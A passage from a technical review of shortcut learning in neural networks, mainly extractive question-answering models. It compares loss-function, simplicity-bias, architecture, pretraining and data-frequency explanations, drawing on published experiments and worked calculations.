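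Pezeshki and colleagues also tested spectral decoupling on images. In Coloured MNIST, the network has to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and each digit is red or green. The colour matches the label in 80 to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. The network scored 23.7% on the test images with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling. The network trained with the penalty had still learned the colours, but it had also learned the shapes, and its predictions were less confident when it was given only a colour.

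That result is weaker evidence than it looks. A quarter of the labels in Coloured MNIST are deliberately wrong, so a network that used only shape could classify at most 75% of the training images correctly, fewer than one that used only colour. Minimising training error should therefore lead a network to rely on colour, so the result doesn't require any further fault in the loss function. Pezeshki and colleagues also point out that both they and the developers of the methods they compare with used the test images to tune their settings.

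In their other test, the network had to say whether a celebrity in a photograph had blond or dark hair, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training photographs. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, but lowered average accuracy by three points. However, the version they used had four settings to tune. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the ordinary method, carefully tuned on the same task, reached 72.8% without any penalty, compared with 81.4% for spectral decoupling. The objective still seems to matter, but the difference is about 9 points rather than 43.

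Gradient starvation can protect a network from overfitting when the strongest features are also reliable outside the training data, because the network ignores the weaker ones. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network that follows the arrows makes no errors on the book, so training does not push it to learn chess, even though the book contains plenty of information about how to play. They don't object to the network learning the arrows as long as it learns other features too.

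### Simplicity bias

Pezeshki and colleagues assume that one feature is stronger. Research on simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple rules before complicated ones, suggests why the stronger feature would be the shortcut.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, studied the order in which networks learn. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch of examples.) They compared each network with a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted inputs, and estimated how much of the network's success at predicting the labels the linear classifier accounted for. In one task, the network sorted photographs into two groups of five categories. When its accuracy first matched that of the best linear classifier, that classifier accounted for 80% of its performance,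 whereas a random classifier of the same accuracy would have accounted for 31%. The linear part also remained through later training, even after the network had fitted every training example.

They conjecture that the pattern continues beyond linear rules, with networks learning more and more complex functions while keeping the earlier ones. They see this as beneficial because it helps explain why networks with far more parameters than examples still do well on new data. It would be harmful, though, if the first rule a network learned and kept were word matching.

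Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) looked for harm from simplicity bias in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible with that feature alone. In their artificial data, every feature predicts the label perfectly. The simple feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, so the boundary needs only one piece. In the complex features, the two classes alternate in bands along the number line, and separating five bands takes four pieces.

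Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network relied on by shuffling a feature's values among the examples and checking whether the network could still tell the classes apart. The network did no better than guessing when they shuffled the simple feature, but its performance didn't change when they shuffled all the complex features at once, even with 249 complex features and only one simple one. The networks could learn the complex features, and did so perfectly when the simple one was missing from the data.

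The result was similar for images that combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone.

Another of their experiments resembles the puzzle of the network that stops at 90 questions out of 100. Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature so that it could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complex feature still predicted all of them. The networks relied entirely on the noisy feature and scored about 95% on new data. Trying other learning rates, batch sizes and optimiser settings didn't help. Accuracy on the training data was higher, between 98.4 and 99.9%, so the networks had apparently memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning to use the complex features.

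This is good evidence that a network can rely on an imperfect cue even when a perfect one is available and learnable. But it doesn't show that cross-entropy in particular is the cause, because Shah and colleagues prove their theorem for the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which is exactly zero once the margin reaches 1. They also only hypothesise that the spurious features in real datasets are simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial images because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They propose a definition for networks with one hidden layer.

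The theory of why models learn simple rules first is similarly limited. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) offers a conjecture about how long networks take to learn a function in successive steps, but proves it only for two-layer networks, a particular class of functions, and certain technical conditions on training. If simplicity bias does carry over to realistic tasks, better data may not fully solve the problem. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the bias can do harm even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut, if examples from one group are more complex for the model than those from another.

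### Why longer training may not help

Puli and colleagues argue that the gradient remaining once the loss has nearly flattened often doesn't lead a network to the intended solution, even after long training. They consider tasks in which the intended feature predicts the label perfectly, so a model could bring its training loss to zero without using the shortcut.

In Puli and colleagues' artificial task, the label y is 1 or −1, and each example is a list of 300 numbers. The first is the shortcut, which agrees with the label 90% of the time and is multiplied by a constant B. The second is the intended feature, which is the label itself, and the other 298 are random numbers unrelated to the label. Puli and colleagues set B to 10 and trained a linear model on 1,000 examples. It classified all of them correctly, with a loss of about one billionth. On test data in which the shortcut agreed with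 the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing. Training for 50,000 passes over the data didn't raise its accuracy above chance.

Their explanation starts from a known property of gradient descent. When a linear model can classify every training example correctly, the logistic loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing. The direction of the weights approaches that of the max-margin solution, which gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible sum of squared weights.

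A small calculation shows why that solution uses the shortcut. Suppose the shortcut fails on only one training example. To reach a margin of 1 on every example with the intended feature, the model needs a weight of 1, whose square is 1. The shortcut's values are ten times larger, so a weight of 0.1 gives all the other examples the same margin, and its square is only 0.01. The exception now has a margin of −1, which must rise by 2. Small weights spread over its 298 random numbers, which distinguish it from the other examples, can add that 2, and their squares sum to about 4/298, or 0.013. The total is about 0.023, compared with 1 for the solution that uses the intended feature. The extra weights slightly change the other examples' margins, and correcting for that raises the total, but it stays far below 1.

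Puli and colleagues prove more generally that, with high probability, the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the intended feature if the shortcut fails on fewer than a tenth of the examples, there are enough random inputs relative to the number of exceptions, and B is large enough. The result doesn't require the model to have more parameters than examples, a condition other researchers had suggested as a cause.

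The result depends heavily on the theorem's assumptions. Puli and colleagues chose B to reflect earlier findings that networks tend to learn shortcuts first, so the theorem assumes that the shortcut is easier and derives the consequences. If B were 1 in the example with one exception, the smallest solution would split the weight almost evenly between the shortcut and the intended feature. The result also depends on the data, which must meet the limit of a tenth.

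Puli and colleagues propose losses that encourage equal margins instead of large ones. They call these losses margin control, and spectral decoupling is one of them. A model that uses the shortcut has larger margins on examples where the shortcut works than on the exceptions, so it has to remove that difference to do well on these losses. They prove that in their linear task, when there are more training examples than input dimensions, only the intended feature can produce equal margins. They dispute the original explanation of why spectral decoupling works, because one of its assumptions fails in this task, yet the method still works there. They also argue that simplicity bias doesn't fully explain shortcut learning, since both features in the task are linear and the model still prefers the shortcut.

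Their experiment most relevant to reading comprehension uses CivilComments, a dataset for classifying online comments as toxic or not, in which mentions of particular demographic groups act as a shortcut. Puli and colleagues divided the comments into 16 groups by label and by the identities mentioned. Ordinary training scored 60.1% on the worst group, and the four margin-control losses scored between 67.8 and 69.9%. When they chose the settings without information about the groups, ordinary training scored 60.7% and the margin-control losses 65.6 to 67.8%. They trained each model only twice, but the improvement is consistent and the training data didn't change. On the photographs of celebrities, changing only the learning rate and weight decay moved the ordinary method's worst-group score by more than 20 points, so the optimiser's settings can matter as much as the loss.

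Researchers who blame training disagree about margins. Shah and colleagues argue that networks end up with a small margin, because a boundary that used all the features would lie further from the examples, while Puli and colleagues blame the pursuit of a large one. The two claims may be compatible, since Pezeshki and colleagues point out that a network can have a large margin in its internal representation and a small one in the original input. Still, the disagreement means that "cross-entropy maximises the margin" does not yet explain what a deep network does with text.

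### Whether the results transfer to reading comprehension

None of the proofs is about a network that reads a passage. Two theoretical papers from 2026 update the argument, but they too start from the assumption that shortcuts are easier.

In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider language models trained by reinforcement learning to reach correct final answers. They assume that a shortcut takes far fewer examples to learn than real reasoning, and that in the training data, the reasoning gives no information about the reward beyond what the shortcut already gives. Given both assumptions, we should expect training to favour the shortcut. But the second assumption also describes a dataset in which the shortcut works on practically every question, and biased data would be enough to explain why a model trained on such a dataset learns the shortcut.

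Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, assume that the network already contains one subnetwork for the shortcut and another for the intended feature. They conclude that gradient descent on the whole training set at once favours the shortcut, while descent on small batches favours the intended feature. If that held for reading comprehension, training on small batches would help prevent shortcuts, and researchers nearly always train these models that way.

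| Source | Model in the proof | Loss | Why the shortcut comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pezeshki and colleagues | Very wide network, treated as linear in its parameters | Cross-entropy | Assumed to be the stronger feature |
| Shah and colleagues | One hidden layer | Hinge | Needs fewer cuts |
| Puli and colleagues | Linear | Cross-entropy | Its input values are larger |
| Chen and colleagues | Not specified | Reward for correct answers | Assumed to need fewer examples |
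| Li, Gai and Zhang | Fully connected, with two separate subnetworks | Squared error | The analysis covers only shortcuts that emerge early |

Only Shah and colleagues explain the preference for simple features using a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on how fast a network learns them. Their measure counts the straight pieces in a decision boundary, which is hard to do for a paraphrase. Matching "when" to a date looks simpler than recognising that "begun" can mean "come out", but after pretraining, BERT may already represent both. Most of the theory describes networks that start from random weights, so we can't use it to predict which would be easier for BERT to learn.

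Gradient descent also approaches the max-margin solution only after very long training, whereas researchers usually fine-tune BERT for only a few passes over the questions. The guarantee about equal margins holds only for a linear model with fewer inputs than examples, but BERT has about a hundred million parameters or more, compared with SQuAD's hundred thousand questions. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that in such models many solutions have equal margins, and not all of them ignore the shortcut. For these models they rely on experiments, which test classification rather than extractive question answering.

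Those who blame training can reply that their main argument doesn't depend on these theorems. It requires only that the network find the shortcut sooner and that the training signal fade once the network answers correctly. The first claim can be tested on real questions, without any theory of simplicity, by training a model on each kind of question separately and counting the steps it needs. The second follows from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, so it applies to extractive questions as it does to any others trained with that loss.

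They can also point out that the argument from data doesn't explain the network that stops at 90 questions out of 100, and that Shah and colleagues' results with a noisy feature show that networks do stop at such a rule. Some of the evidence does come from reading comprehension. Lewis and Fan left biased SQuAD questions unchanged, trained a model to generate the question as well as the answer, and found that it relied on the shortcut much less than standard models did. But they changed the architecture as well as the objective, so their comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the loss.

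## The case that network structure, size and pretraining are the cause

The structure of Lewis and Fan's model may partly explain its results. A third explanation of shortcuts attributes them to a network's structure, size and pretraining. Structure determines which calculations take the network one step and which take many. Size affects how complicated a rule it can represent, and pretraining determines what it can already recognise when training on questions begins. On this view, two networks trained on the same questions with the same loss can learn different rules because different rules are easier for each to learn.

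### How structure could favour a shortcut

Attention is the obvious suspect for word matching. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, describe a network that uses BiDAF's two-way attention. It scores the link between question word s and passage word j as

M = W₁u + W₂h + W₃(u ⊙ h)

Here u and h are lists of numbers that represent the two words in context, the Ws are learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. Suppose W₁ and W₂ are zero and W₃ adds up the products. If "journal" has the values (2, 1) in both the question and the passage, the score is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. An unrelated passage word with the values (−1, 2) scores −2 + 2 = 0. A single operation therefore identifies the words that the question and passage share. In one of the two directions of attention, the network then keeps only each passage word's highest score against any question word,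 so a passage word needs to match only one question word to stand out.

This shows that word overlap is easy to compute, but not that attention makes networks prefer it. Words with similar meanings also tend to have similar values, so the same operation helps with simple paraphrases. Jia and Liang's logistic regression had no attention, yet it also did badly on their adversarial questions.

The answer-position shortcut has a similar explanation. BERT adds a learned list of numbers for each position to the representation of the word there, so the word's position is available from the first layer. XLNet, another pretrained transformer, instead encodes how far apart two words are. *Look at the First Sentence* (2020) tests the shortcut with a training set of 28,263 SQuAD questions whose answers are all in the first sentence, and reports that XLNet's relative encoding reduces the bias "to some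 extent". But XLNet's pretraining also differs from BERT's, so the encoding may not account for the whole reduction. The data also matters, because only 32% of the answers in the full training set of 87,599 questions are in the first sentence, so a network that always looked there would usually be wrong.

The output layer of an extractive model gives each passage word one score as the start of the answer and another as the end. It doesn't check whether the chosen words satisfy every part of the question, so a network can do well with features that reflect only a word such as "when" or "producer" from the question. When Jiang and Bansal added misleading documents, their networks sometimes marked an answer that began in one document and ended several documents later, which they attribute to predicting the start and end separately. This shows poor coordination between the two predictions, but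 it is still conjecture that this kind of output layer leads networks to use little of the question.

### Changing the network on HotpotQA

Jiang and Bansal come closest to testing network structure on reading comprehension itself. One HotpotQA question asks what the IFFHS, a football statistics body, voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. A system is meant to work out that his father is Peter Schmeichel and then look up Peter's award, World's Best Goalkeeper. But only the document containing the award mentions an IFFHS vote in 1992, so a system can find the answer by matching those words, without identifying the father. Jiang and Bansal sampled 50 questions that link two articles through a shared person or thing, and found shortcuts like this in 26 of them.

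To make the shortcut fail, they copied the document containing the answer, changed the answer to a false one such as "World's Best Defender", and replaced the names that connected the copy to the question's other document. The copy still matches the question's words, but it is no longer about Kasper's father. A random title could reveal which document was the copy, so they also added a genuine document with the same title. They checked 50 altered examples by hand and found none in which the false answer was also valid.

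They then compared a network that reads the question once (one-hop) with one that reads it twice (two-hop). The two-hop network has a control unit, which gives each question word a weight at each reading. It can focus on "father of Kasper Schmeichel" the first time and on the vote the second time. Jiang and Bansal also trained it to mark the linking entity, here Peter Schmeichel, which gave it labels that the one-hop network didn't have. Fortunately, they also tested versions without the extra labels and without the control unit. The scores are exact match:

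| Network | Ordinary training, ordinary test | Ordinary training, misleading documents | Training with misleading documents, same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop | 42.3 | 26.7 | 37.7 |
| Two-hop, no extra labels | 43.3 | 31.8 | 37.4 |
| Two-hop, no control unit | 46.1 | 32.5 | 40.3 |
| Two-hop, complete | 47.7 | 34.7 | 40.7 |

With ordinary training data and no extra labels, the two-hop network scored 5.1 points higher than the one-hop network on the misleading documents, but only 1 point higher on the ordinary test. We would expect this if structure affects reliance on shortcuts, because the gain is mostly on questions where the shortcut fails. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of structure, because this two-hop network also has a second attention layer with its own parameters.

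The last column supports the structural explanation less. Adding altered examples to the training set raised the one-hop network's score by 11 points, and the two-hop structure then gave no advantage without the extra labels. The control unit's contribution also fell from 2.3 points to 0.4. So in this experiment, structure mattered mainly when the shortcut still worked on the training data. More informative labels also helped as much as a new structure. When Jiang and Bansal trained the one-hop network to mark the supporting sentences as well as the answer, its score on the misleading documents rose from 26.7 to 34.0 with no altered examples in training.

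### Comparing hundreds of models trained on SQuAD

A much broader comparison found almost no effect of structure. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) evaluated over 350 transformer models on SQuAD and 15 other question-answering datasets. Nearly all the models had learned the task from SQuAD's training questions. They plotted each model's F1 on SQuAD against its average F1 on the other datasets, and counted a model as more robust if that average was higher than the trend for fully fine-tuned models predicts from its SQuAD score. This prevents a model from looking robust only because it is better at answering questions in general.

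The models belonged to three families. Encoder-only models such as BERT let each word attend to words on both sides, decoder-only models such as GPT-2 let each word attend only to earlier ones, and encoder-decoder models such as T5 combine the two. All three families were equally robust when they used the same span-marking output layer. Size also made little difference. The size comparison is better controlled because Awadalla and colleagues compared models only within the BERT and GPT-2 groups, which kept the structure and pretraining text the same.

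The result for the three families is harder to interpret because their pretraining texts differed, as the researchers acknowledge. A family whose structure encouraged shortcuts could still follow the common trend if better pretraining compensated for it. Most comparisons of named models, such as BiDAF against BERT, have this problem because newer models usually differ from older ones in structure, size and pretraining all at once. Such comparisons can help a user choose a model, but they seldom isolate the effect of architecture.

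The study's tests also limit what it can show about shortcuts. Awadalla and colleagues measured how well models performed on text from different sources, such as news articles and Amazon reviews, and a shortcut learned from SQuAD may work there too. For example, Weissenborn and colleagues' simple rule works on part of NewsQA, one of the 15 datasets. Two models could therefore be equally robust by this measure even if one relied much more on word matching. And since every model was a transformer, the study can't show whether attention itself causes models to learn shortcuts.

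Some models learned to generate the answer as text, using pretrained weights, instead of marking its span with a new output layer. When trained on only a few SQuAD examples, they were more robust than models with the new layer. That fits the idea that the usual output layer encourages narrow solutions, but the training objective also differed, since the text-generating models learned to predict words rather than positions. For GPT models trained to generate answers, robustness fell as the number of SQuAD examples rose from 16 to 1,024. This suggests that pretraining had given them some ability that transferred between datasets and that learning from SQuAD weakened it.

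### Pretraining and rare exceptions

The cleanest test of pretraining comes from related tasks rather than reading comprehension. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied sentence-pair inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained models on MNLI, a dataset of 393,000 sentence pairs. When the second sentence in an MNLI pair is made up of words from the first, it usually follows from the first, so a model can learn to predict that it follows whenever the overlap is high.

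They tested for this shortcut with HANS, a dataset in which word overlap doesn't predict the answer. One pair is "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and "The manager saw the tourists". Every word of the second sentence occurs in the first, but the second doesn't follow, because the actors saw the tourists. The second sentence does follow from the first in half of the pairs, so a model that always said yes would score 50%.

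Their second task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The models trained on pairs from the website Quora, and the researchers tested them on PAWS, which contains pairs like "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" Each accuracy is an average over five training runs:

| Model | Pretraining text | MNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
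| BERT-base, random starting weights | None | 67.9% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 16GB | 84.5% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 16GB | 86.2% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 160GB | 87.4% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160GB | 89.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |

The first two models have the same structure, size and training pairs, so the 12.6-point improvement on HANS must come from pretraining. Tripling BERT's size added another 8.9 points. RoBERTa-base beat BERT-base by 11.6 points, though their pretraining differs in both method and amount of text. These gains did not carry over reliably to PAWS, where pretraining made BERT-base slightly worse.

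Tu and colleagues then looked for the source of the improvement in the training data. MNLI contains 727 pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first but doesn't follow from it. These pairs, about one in 540, give a model some evidence against the shortcut. The researchers removed pairs in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, starting with those with the highest word overlap. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models did no better than chance on HANS, like the models without pretraining. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not have this effect.

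Pretraining therefore helped the models learn from the few pairs that contradict the overlap shortcut, but it was of little use once those pairs were gone. This helps explain the earlier example of the network that stops at 90 questions out of 100, because it suggests that the network's starting point affects how much it can learn from the other 10. The exceptions also have to be learnable from a few examples. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on HANS, which uses a handful of sentence templates, accuracy quickly reached 100%. On PAWS, whose sentences are on average more than twice as long, the models struggled to reach about 90% with nearly 12,000 examples. The Quora pairs contained only 247 such exceptions, which may explain why pretraining didn't help there.

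Training length also mattered. BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes over the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Longer training didn't help in Puli and colleagues' linear task. Pretraining may explain the difference, since a pretrained network already has features that can account for the exceptions, but nobody has tested this by running both kinds of model on the same task.

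### The same network trained a hundred times

Networks can learn different rules even when they have the same structure, size, pretraining, training data and objective. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training pairs and the random starting weights of the small output layer. On ordinary MNLI questions, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

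The 100 networks varied widely on HANS. Some questions swap subject and object, to test whether a model recognises that "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Scores on these ranged from 0% to 66%. Every network did badly on some other constructions. For example, none got more than 4% right when the first sentence was passive, as in "The senators were helped by the managers", and the second was "The senators helped the managers". So chance determined how much a network relied on word overlap for some constructions, while for others the ingredients the networks shared led all 100 to the same mistake.

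McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many solutions that fit the data equally well, and that BERT's inductive bias is too weak to choose consistently among them. They propose either a stronger inductive bias or training data that covers more kinds of sentence. Later work supports the first part of this account. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the runs that relied on overlap and those that generalised better lie in separate basins, which are regions of low-loss weights separated by weights with higher loss. But the models may also not have finished learning. McCoy and colleagues stopped training after three passes over the data, when, according to Tu and colleagues, accuracy on HANS is still rising.

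This much variation makes single training runs poor evidence about structure. On the HANS questions where word overlap gives the wrong answer and the shared words are scattered through the first sentence, the 100 scores had a standard deviation of 12 points. The difference between two runs of the same network would then have a standard deviation of 12 × √2, or about 17 points. Jiang and Bansal's two-hop structure gained 5 points, and they give one score for each network. Their statistical tests resample results rather than repeat the training, so the tests can't rule out a lucky run. Scores on a test set that mixes many kinds of question probably vary less than scores on one part of HANS. When Awadalla and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large on SQuAD, for example, its average robustness didn't change substantially.

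### Changing one component

Experiments on small networks can isolate a single structural choice. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed only the activation function, the fixed formula each unit applies to its input before passing on the result. The usual choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Their images combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph, much like those Shah and colleagues used. In the training images, both parts indicated the correct label. In each of two test sets, only one part did, so the results showed which part the network was using. With ReLU, the network relied entirely on the digit and did no better than chance (10%) when only the photograph was informative. The researchers then searched for two new activation functions, one that worked well on the digit test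 and one that worked well on the photograph test. They trained networks with these functions on the same ambiguous images, and each network shifted towards the part its function favoured.

The training images and gradient descent both stayed the same, so neither alone can explain the preference for the digit. Teney and colleagues conclude that it reflects the fit between the network and the data. On this account, how simple a cue is depends partly on the network's structure. Depth may also have an effect. Lai and Jin (2025), in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, summarise controlled experiments by Hermann and colleagues in which deeper non-linear networks had a stronger shortcut bias.

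The activation-function result has important limits. The search chose the function using validation images in which only the desired part was informative, so the choice drew on knowledge of the intended solution that the training images didn't contain. With enough training, the networks went back to relying mainly on the simpler features. They were also small, fully connected image classifiers, which are very different from a pretrained transformer reading a passage.

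A model's structure can also prevent a shortcut by hiding the cue. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained six-layer transformers to evaluate arithmetic expressions step by step, keeping only the last digit of each result. To evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), a model doubles 2 to get 4, squares it to get 16, keeps the 6, and adds 1 to get 7. One model had access to all of its written working, while a recursive model had access only to the current step (a frame) and the answer from each smaller step.

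The researchers planted six different shortcuts in the training data. In one, a value from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer, so a model given the whole trace could copy it. They then tested both models on expressions where the two values no longer matched. The full-trace model got 7.0% right and gave the planted value 92.7% of the time, while the recursive model got 87.3% right. Across all six shortcuts, the full-trace model scored between 0.3 and 14.7%, and the recursive model between 86.0 and 99.7%. Lack of capacity doesn't explain the difference, because Yang and colleagues prove that a full-trace transformer can imitate the recursive model with only a fixed number of extra layers and a proportional increase in parameters.

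This is strong evidence that the information available to a network affects which rule it learns. But the two models had the same layers, so the experiment tests the effect of removing an input cue as much as the effect of architecture. It also used reasoning traces, not passages. In the arithmetic task, the researchers knew exactly which information each step needed and could safely hide the rest. A reading system usually has to read the text to find out which parts it needs, and hiding the wrong parts can force it to use a shortcut, as happened with Min and colleagues' single-paragraph model on HotpotQA.

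## The case that frequency and ease of learning act together

In Tu and colleagues' experiments on sentence pairs, pretraining helped models resist the word-overlap shortcut only while the training data still contained a few pairs that contradicted it. A fourth explanation generalizes this finding, proposing that what a model learns depends on both how often the shortcut fails in training and how easily that model can learn the shortcut compared with the intended solution. If so, there is no general answer to whether the data or the model is to blame, because the effect of each depends on the other. For example, a model that learns to recognize paraphrases easily may need only a handful of exceptions, while thousands may be too few for one that doesn't.

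Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that frequency and ease of learning act together. They wanted to explain why BERT still relies on the word-overlap shortcut after training on MNLI, even though a classifier that reads BERT's internal representations can identify who did what to whom with over 90% accuracy. About 90% of the MNLI training pairs with this kind of overlap fit the shortcut, but the other 10% contradict it, so the training data includes some evidence against it. Lovering and colleagues suggest that BERT relies on word overlap because overlap is easier for it to extract than who did what to whom.

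### Measuring ease in bits

To test this, researchers need a measure of how easy a pattern is to learn. Lovering et al. and Shinoda et al. both use minimum description length, the smallest number of bits needed to send the correct answers to someone who already has the inputs. Nobody can compute it exactly, so both groups estimate it by training models.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, explain the method with two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the inputs, but only Alice has the answers. If they share a model that gives the correct answer probability p, Alice can send that answer to Bob in −log₂ p bits. This takes 2 bits if the model guesses evenly among four options, and about 0.15 bits if p is 0.9.

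Alice and Bob have no trained model at the start, so they train one as they go. Alice sends a small first block of answers at the cost of guessing. Both then train identical models on that block and use them to send the next one, and they retrain from scratch on everything sent so far before each further block. This procedure is the online code, and its total cost is

L = Σᵢ Σₙ −log₂ p(yₙ | xₙ, θᵢ)

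Here xₙ is an input and yₙ its correct answer. The outer sum runs over the blocks and the inner sum over the answers in each block. θᵢ is the model trained on all the earlier blocks. θ₀ has no earlier blocks to train on, so it guesses.

Suppose Alice sends the answers to 1,000 four-option questions in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. The first block takes 200 bits. If the model has learned enough from it to give the correct answers a probability of 0.5, the second block takes 400 bits. If the probability then rises to 0.9, the third takes about 76, for a total of 676. With a harder pattern, the model might still be guessing after 100 questions and reach 0.9 only after 500. The total would then be 1,076 bits, although both models end up equally good. Guessing on all 1,000 questions would take 2,000 bits.

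Accuracy alone does not always show such differences. Voita and Titov trained one classifier to predict parts of speech from the lowest layer of a pretrained language model, and another to predict tags assigned to words at random. The second was more accurate (96.3% against 93.7%) because it could memorise the random tags. But sending the random tags took 302 kbits (thousands of bits), compared with 173 for the real parts of speech.

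A description length depends on the learner as well as the pattern. In *Rissanen Data Analysis*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) point out that Alice and Bob have to agree in advance on the architecture, the optimiser and the starting weights. All the model-side factors therefore affect the result. If a shortcut has a short description for BERT, we know BERT learns it easily, but not whether that is due to its attention, pretraining or loss function.

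### Exceptions and ease in grammatical tasks

Lovering and colleagues give each of their tasks one intended feature, which always predicts the label, and one shortcut cue, which usually does. They vary the share of training examples in which the cue appears without the intended feature and is therefore misleading. They call the ease of a feature its extractability, and measure how easy the intended feature is relative to the cue with the ratio

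relative extractability = MDL(cue) / MDL(intended feature)

A ratio above 1 means that the intended feature is the easier of the two.

Lovering and colleagues first trained a small recurrent network on 200,000 lists of ten numbers. The cue was always the presence of the number 2, which took about 0.4 kbits to describe. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1 (0.29 kbits), the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training lists were exceptions. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers matched (398 kbits), the network kept relying on the cue even when exceptions made up a large share of the data. The 398 figure is inflated, since guessing 200,000 yes-or-no labels would take only 200 kbits. They attribute this to overfitting on the small early blocks of data. The figures are more useful for ranking the features than for measuring how much harder one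 is than another.

Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using 20 artificial datasets that each paired a grammatical rule with a cue. In one, the rule was that the verb must agree with its subject, and the cue was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" follows the rule and contains the cue. Exceptions contained the cue but broke the rule, as in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman". They started with 2,000 sentences and set the share of exceptions at seven levels between 0 and 50%.

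Relative extractability varied widely among these pairs. In one dataset, grammatical sentences began with particular words such as "often". For BERT, the description length was 12 bits for that cue and 150 for agreement, a ratio of 0.08. In another dataset, the verb agreed with the nearest noun. Lovering and colleagues give description lengths of 305 bits for that cue and 113 for real agreement, a ratio of 2.7.

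Models generally did better on datasets with a higher ratio. The rank correlation between the ratio and the test score averaged over all levels of exceptions was 0.79 for BERT, 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5. When the intended feature was easier than the cue, models learned it even if the training data contained no exceptions. When it was much harder, they needed many exceptions to learn it.

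For some pairs, models didn't learn a shortcut even when the cue never failed in the training set, which is a problem for the argument that biased data is enough to produce one. The same models did rely on cues in other datasets, so they have no fixed tendency towards shortcuts either.

The evidence has limits. For T5, the difficulty of the intended feature alone predicted the scores much better (a correlation of −0.91) than the ratio did, and the ease of the cue made almost no difference. T5 may have made more errors on hard rules whether or not a shortcut was available. Lovering and colleagues also say they haven't shown that extractability is a cause. They suggest testing this by training a model on a related task, such as parsing, to make the intended feature easier to extract, and then checking whether the model needs fewer exceptions.

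*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes a similar pattern in work on images by Hermann and Lampinen. When two features were equally reliable, networks mostly used the one that was easier to read off the untrained network, and they sometimes relied on an easy feature over a more reliable one. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) finds the same tendency with a different training method, as its title indicates.

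### How the two factors could trade off

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of how frequency and ease combine. They treat a network as if it chose the rule that gives the shortest total description of the training data:

total cost = L(rule) + N × D(rule)

L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule's mistakes require. A shortcut has a lower L and a higher D than the intended solution.

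Suppose each question has two possible answers, and describing the intended solution takes 4,000 bits more than describing the shortcut. If the shortcut is right 90% of the time, correcting its mistakes takes about 0.47 bits per question, so the intended solution gives the shorter total description after about 8,500 questions (4,000 ÷ 0.47). If the shortcut is right 99% of the time, the corrections take about 0.08 bits per question, and the intended solution gives the shorter total only after about 50,000 questions. If pretraining halves the difference between the two rules to 2,000 bits, the 8,500 questions needed at 90% accuracy drop to about 4,300. If the shortcut is always right, the intended solution never gives the shorter total, however large the dataset.

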